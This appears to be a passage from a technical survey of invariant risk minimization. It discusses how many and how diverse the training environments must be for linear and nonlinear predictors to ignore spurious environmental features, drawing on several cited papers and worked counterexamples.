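All three predictors are feasible, and the objective selects the last one, as does pooled training. Swapping z_e1 and z_e2 swaps the two environments, so pooled training must give both features the same weight, and the best such rule is z_c + z_e1 + z_e2. The constraint therefore doesn't change the solution in this example.

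The general construction looks for a direction p that satisfies

pᵀμ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ in every training environment,

where μ̃ is a constant. The feature pᵀz_e then has the best coefficient 2μ̃ everywhere. There is one equation for each environment and one unknown for each environmental feature, so a solution exists if E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent.

When all the variances are equal, a third environment removes the misleading direction if its mean is not on the line through the first two means. Let B be the part of Φ that acts on z_e. Then one w can be optimal in every environment only if Bμ_e is the same in all of them. If the third mean is (1, 1), the differences between the means point in two independent directions, and B has to map both to zero, so B = 0 and the objective selects the predictor based on z_c alone. If the third mean is (0.5, 0.5), it lies on the line through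 the first two, and the best coefficient on (z_e1 + z_e2)/√2 is still √2, so the third environment does not remove the misleading direction.

### An extra environment when the variances differ

The theorem has an exception at E = d_e + 1. Its proof requires that a ratio, computed from the linear relations among the means, differ between two environments. With d_e + 1 environments there is only one such relation, so the ratio is the same in every environment. The conclusion still holds if all the variances are equal, as in the example with the third mean (1, 1), but it can fail if they differ.

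Suppose there is one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, and one environmental feature. The environmental feature has mean y and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2y and variance 3 in the second. Consider the rule

(1 + √2)·z_c + z_e.

Given y = 1, the rule's output has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean 4.41 and variance 8.83 in the second. The variance is twice the mean in both, so the best multiplier is 1 in both and the rule is feasible. It is right in about 90% of cases in the first environment and 93% in the second, compared with 84% for the best predictor based on z_c. Two environments are therefore not enough here, even though there is only one environmental feature.

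With d_e + 2 environments, the condition holds for almost all parameters and the proof works, so 12 environments are enough for ten environmental features with unequal variances. The sharper dimension count for the 2019 theorem also gave 12 for a representation of rank 10.

### Predictors that use only environmental features

A small dependence on environmental features might do little harm, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the dependence can be total. When E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, there is a feasible predictor that ignores z_c altogether. It makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where

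σ_e·μ̃ > ‖μ_c‖/σ_c,

as long as the labels are not too unbalanced. Both sides are signal-to-noise ratios, for the feature pᵀz_e on the left and for the invariant features on the right. In the two-feature example they are 0.71 and 0.5, which is why z_e1 + z_e2 beats z_c in training.

To see how often this happens, Rosenfeld and colleagues drew environmental means at random. With unit variances, the purely environmental predictor outperformed the invariant one until there were roughly d_e − d_c environments, or about 90 for 100 environmental and ten invariant features.

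Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained the gradient-penalty version on data with three invariant and six environmental features, then tested it with the environmental means reversed. With up to six training environments, the method usually did about as badly as pooled training. With more than six, its accuracy came close to the best invariant predictor's 71.9%. A few runs succeeded with exactly six, and they suspect this is because the misleading predictor is then a single point, which the optimizer can miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the pooled solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

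### Fewer environments under stronger assumptions

The number of environments needed depends on which properties of the data a method uses. Invariant risk minimization uses only the best prediction of the label from the features. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) uses the distribution of the inputs given the label. In the Gaussian model, this distribution is stable across environments for the invariant features.

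Their simplest method computes the average input with label 1 in each environment. These averages differ only in the environmental directions, so d_e + 1 of them are enough to identify all of those directions. The method then removes them and fits an ordinary classifier to what remains. It needs as many environments as Rosenfeld's theorem requires, but it replaces the difficult bi-level problem with standard matrix computations. With k classes whose means shift in different directions, each environment provides more information, so d_e/k + 1 environments are enough, with d_e/k rounded up. For ten environmental features and five classes, that is three environments.

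A variant of the method compares covariances instead of averages. The covariance of the inputs given the label is the sum of an invariant part and a part proportional to σ_e². Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part, and the difference shows every environmental direction. Two environments are therefore enough whenever their values of σ_e² differ. However, this variant requires the distribution of the invariant features given the label to be the same in every environment, and imposing that requirement in Example 1 selects the wrong input.

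*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) allows the covariance of the environmental features to be almost arbitrary, as long as it includes a random component in each environment. Its algorithm divides the environments into small groups and in each round uses a new group to find the largest projection of the features whose covariance given the label is the same throughout the group. A projection that equalizes the covariances in one group is unlikely to equalize them in another, so each round removes about half of the remaining environmental dimensions and, with high probability, no invariant ones. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d_e. For example, about ten rounds would reduce 1,024 environmental dimensions to one. The guarantee assumes unlimited data from each environment and a known number of invariant features.

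Random covariances do not help invariant risk minimization itself. Chen and colleagues prove that when E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, there is still a feasible predictor that uses only environmental features. For such predictors, the constraints are again ellipsoids through the origin. When there are as many environments as dimensions, the ellipsoids generally meet in an even number of points, so they must meet somewhere besides the origin. In the two-feature example, the ellipsoids are circles whose diameters run from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). They meet at the origin and at (½, ½), which gives the misleading direction.

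### Environments drawn at random

All of these results concern predictors that work in every possible environment. In *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022) require a predictor to work only in most environments. They assume that training and future environments are independent draws from the same distribution over interventions. They therefore don't need to assume linear general position or rule out effects that happen to cancel.

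Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023) study linear models with n input variables, starting with representations that select a subset of the variables. A representation counts as approximately invariant in an environment if the gradient of the risk with respect to w is small there. They fix w in advance, so each representation divides the possible interventions into those where it passes this test and those where it fails. Standard learning theory then bounds the probability that a representation that passes on all the training interventions fails on a new one. If the number of training environments is of order n⁴/δ, this probability is at most δ, with high probability over the choice of training environments. For representations that are general linear maps, n⁸ replaces n⁴.

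A chain of 20 variables shows what the weaker goal makes possible. X1 is always 1, and each later variable copies the one before it unless an intervention fixes it at 0, which happens with probability ½. Only the last variable directly causes the target. X1 looks like an invariant predictor in every environment except the one where all 19 later variables copy, which has a probability of about one in 500,000. A worst-case guarantee would require seeing that environment, but a probabilistic guarantee doesn't, because the environment will hardly ever occur in future either.

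The bound is of little practical use. Even ignoring its unknown constant, it would require 200,000 environments for ten variables and a failure probability of 5%. In simulations with seven variables, between three and 20 training environments were enough for most approximately invariant representations to remain so in most new environments. Fewer remained approximately invariant when the new environments came from a different family of interventions.

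*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) has separate theorems for growth in samples and growth in environments. When the number of environments is fixed and only the samples increase, its consistency theorem covers only the observed environments. The other theorem applies when the number of environments grows and each contributes a limited amount of data.

### Classification when the features determine the label

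For some classification problems, no number of environments is enough. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* studies labels that depend on which side of a plane the invariant features lie, possibly with random label errors. If the training data have a gap around the plane, a slightly tilted plane fits just as well. A new environment may have inputs in the region where the two planes disagree, so no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error there. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because a linear function's values on a small region determine it everywhere.

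The paper therefore assumes support overlap, which means that the invariant features take no values in new environments that they did not take in training. Even then, the environmental features can cause failures. Suppose an invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and equals the label, and an environmental feature agrees with it in more than half of the cases, with a different frequency in each environment. Consider the rule that predicts 1 when

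2·(invariant feature) + (environmental feature) ≥ 1.5.

The rule makes no errors on the four possible inputs, so it satisfies the constraint under 0-1 loss in any number of training environments. But if the environmental feature takes the value 2 in a new environment, the rule always predicts 1.

Under the paper's assumptions, pooled training and invariant risk minimization both succeed if the support condition also holds for the environmental features, and both can fail otherwise. The condition holds in the Gaussian model because Gaussian features can take any value.

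The paper proposes choosing the accurate invariant predictor whose output has the lowest entropy, which discourages the use of unnecessary features. In a ten-dimensional version of the cow and camel problem with three environments, the gradient-penalty method had an error rate of 45%, and adding an entropy penalty reduced it to zero. With six environments, however, the combined method had an error rate of 43%, while pooled training with only the entropy penalty had 2%.

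### Diversity matters more than number

The example with the third mean (0.5, 0.5) showed that an additional environment can be useless. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a separation parameter γ to measure how much environments differ. At each value of the invariant features, they compute the mean of each environmental feature in every environment and take the range of that mean across environments. γ is the root mean square of the largest range among the features, taken over the values of the invariant features.

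A large γ shows that at least one feature changes substantially, but some combination of features may still not change at all. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use the matrix

F = the sum of (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ over all pairs of environments.

Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. In the two-feature example with only the first two environments, this eigenvalue is 0 and its eigenvector is (1, 1), the misleading direction. The table shows the effect of adding a third environment.

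| Third mean | Largest difference in a single feature's mean | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 1 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

With unlimited data, (0.5, 0.6) is as good as (1, 1). With finite data it is far worse. In a related linear regression model, Zhou and colleagues find that the necessary sample size is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue, which suggests about 100 times as many examples for (0.5, 0.6). If that eigenvalue grows in line with γ², the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

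k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where d is the number of inputs and k the number of invariant dimensions. Doubling γ then has the same effect as quadrupling the number of environments.

However diverse the environments are, F has a zero eigenvalue if there are fewer than d − k + 1 of them, which is one more than the number of environmental dimensions. Fewer environments can be enough if the environmental features vary in a simpler way, but this criterion doesn't cover that case.

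In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features found from 20% to 100%. The image results are harder to interpret. On Colored MNIST, greater diversity raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for invariant risk minimization, but also from 54% to 76% for pooled training. The low setting was γ = 0, where colour is equally reliable in every environment. The exact constraint could not have distinguished colour from shape there, so the 7-point advantage of invariant risk minimization at γ = 0 must have another source. On photographs of birds against land or water, Zhou and colleagues increased diversity by weakening the link between bird and background, which makes the task easier for any method.

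### When the invariant features are hard to compute

Finding the invariant features may take too long even with diverse environments and enough data. Zhou and colleagues start with a supervised problem where the label depends on the inputs only through a hidden combination of a few of them. They assume that no fast algorithm can find this combination, although an exhaustive search could find it with a moderate amount of data. They then add one environmental feature to the inputs, equal to the label times a factor that differs between environments, plus noise.

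The hidden combination is now the predictive invariant direction. Two environments are enough to identify it uniquely, using a score that rewards prediction and penalizes differences between environments. But a fast algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem, contrary to the assumption that no fast algorithm can. Zhou and colleagues stress that the hardness result depends on this assumption, which they do not derive from a standard conjecture. The difficulty also comes from the original prediction problem, which does not involve invariance. The construction shows that having several environments need not make such a problem easier.

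In January 2025, Gu and colleagues published a proof that invariant causal prediction is NP-hard even with two environments, which rules out a fast algorithm assuming only that P ≠ NP. This result concerns the worst case, so particular problems can be much easier. Zhou and colleagues list several favourable cases, such as when the environmental features' correlations with the label visibly change while those of the invariant features stay constant. In their simulations of difficult cases, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

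### Why counting environments fails for nonlinear representations

The linear results all rely on counting parameters and equations. A linear Φ has a limited number of free parameters, each environment adds equations, and with enough equations only the invariant features remain. A nonlinear Φ can treat each region of the input space separately, so there is no fixed number of parameters to exhaust. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that it is unclear how to express the idea of lost degrees of freedom for nonlinear representations, and they take their results to show that the idea is wrong. Linear general position has no available nonlinear counterpart.

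A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose both labels are equally common and there is one environmental feature with variance 1, whose mean is y in the first environment and 2y in the second. With linear functions, these two environments are enough to exclude it. A nonlinear Φ can instead sort its values into three groups:

- a narrow interval around 1, together with one about 3.5 times as wide around −0.5
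- the mirror image of this group, around −1 and 0.5
- all other values.

In the first group, y = 1 in about 40% of cases in both environments, because the widths are chosen to make the two percentages equal. By symmetry, the percentage is 60% in the mirror-image group and 50% among all other values. The grouping is therefore feasible and carries some information about the label. Adding it to the invariant features keeps the predictor feasible and lowers its risk, so the best invariant predictor does not solve the exact bi-level problem. In a new environment with mean −y, the 40% and 60% are swapped. A further environment would add another equation, but Φ can also add another interval, so counting equations no longer shows how many environments are sufficient.

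### A predictor that is invariant on nearly all training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear theorem concerns the penalized objective, which adds to the risk a multiple of its squared gradient with respect to w. They construct a predictor that has a tiny penalty but behaves in new environments like one trained on the pooled data. The construction relies on high-dimensional Gaussian samples lying at a nearly constant distance from their mean. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, this distance is about 10.

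1. Draw a ball around μ_e and another around −μ_e for every training environment. A radius of 14.1 is enough for the balls to contain all but at most four in a million training examples.
2. If z_e lies inside one of the balls, let Φ output only z_c, with zeros in place of the environmental features.
3. If z_e lies outside all of them, let Φ output both z_c and z_e.
4. Use the classifier from pooled training on z_c and z_e.

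On the training data, this predictor agrees with the best invariant predictor except in those few cases per million. If the mean in a new environment is at least 19.2 from the centre of every ball, each ball lies more than five standard deviations from that mean. Almost no new example then falls inside a ball, so the predictor matches the pooled classifier on nearly all of them. Its error rate in the new environment is about 97.5% or higher if the new mean also points far enough in the direction opposite to the training means and the pooled classifier suits all the training environments reasonably well.

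The predictor violates the bi-level constraint because the best classifier outside the balls differs between environments, so the gradient is not exactly zero. But the squared gradient shrinks roughly with the square of the share of examples outside the balls, while the reduction in risk from using z_e there shrinks only in proportion to that share. For a fixed penalty weight and enough dimensions, this predictor can therefore have a lower penalized objective than the invariant one. A finite data set may contain no examples outside the balls, and then the data do not distinguish the two predictors.

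Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that in the nonlinear case, the method does not fundamentally improve on pooled training. The theorem supports the narrower claim that a low value of the penalized objective does not guarantee good predictions in distant environments. It does not show that training a neural network would produce a function with such carefully placed balls. Reversing the mean of a single training environment would not cause a failure, because the construction includes a ball around −μ_e.

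### What positive nonlinear results assume

Results that identify the right predictor without linearity restrict the problem in other ways. Patel's theorem on invariant sets allows any relation between the variables, but Φ may only select variables, which leaves a finite list of candidates. The theorem also assumes that the environments rule out every wrong candidate. Toyota and Fukumizu allow any continuous Φ, but they assume that invariance in training implies invariance everywhere. The grouping into intervals violates this assumption, as would any similar grouping for more environments.

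Another approach restricts how environments can vary. Parulekar and colleagues report a proof by Kamath and colleagues that two training environments are almost always enough if the data distribution is an analytic function of the parameters that define the environment. An analytic function that is zero on a small region is zero everywhere, so a representation that is not invariant in general can look invariant only for exceptional pairs of environments. This reasoning works for a finite list of representations, but it cannot cover all linear representations in the Gaussian model, even though the distribution there is also analytic in the means and variances. This is because any two environments with linearly independent means have a misleading direction in that model, and the direction is different for each pair.

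*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) requires the mean squared error of a prediction function to be the same at every value of the prediction. This holds for the causal function if its errors are independent of its predictions. In a single environment, the condition is too weak to identify the causal function, so the paper adds an orthogonality assumption. In Example 1, for instance, every least-squares regression satisfies the condition within one environment because the variables are Gaussian. With several environments, the paper relies on the differences between them and requires the condition to hold in each, although the size of the error may vary from one environment to another. Among the linear rules in Example 1, this leaves only Y = X1 and the null predictor, the same two that satisfy the constraint of invariant risk minimization.

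For images, a practical compromise is to train a network in the usual way and then look for invariant directions among its learned features. Wang and colleagues took this approach because their method does not apply directly to nonlinear data, and the approach raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples in several real data sets. Their guarantee applies only if the network has turned the input into a linear mixture of invariant and environmental features, which nobody can check without knowing what those features are.
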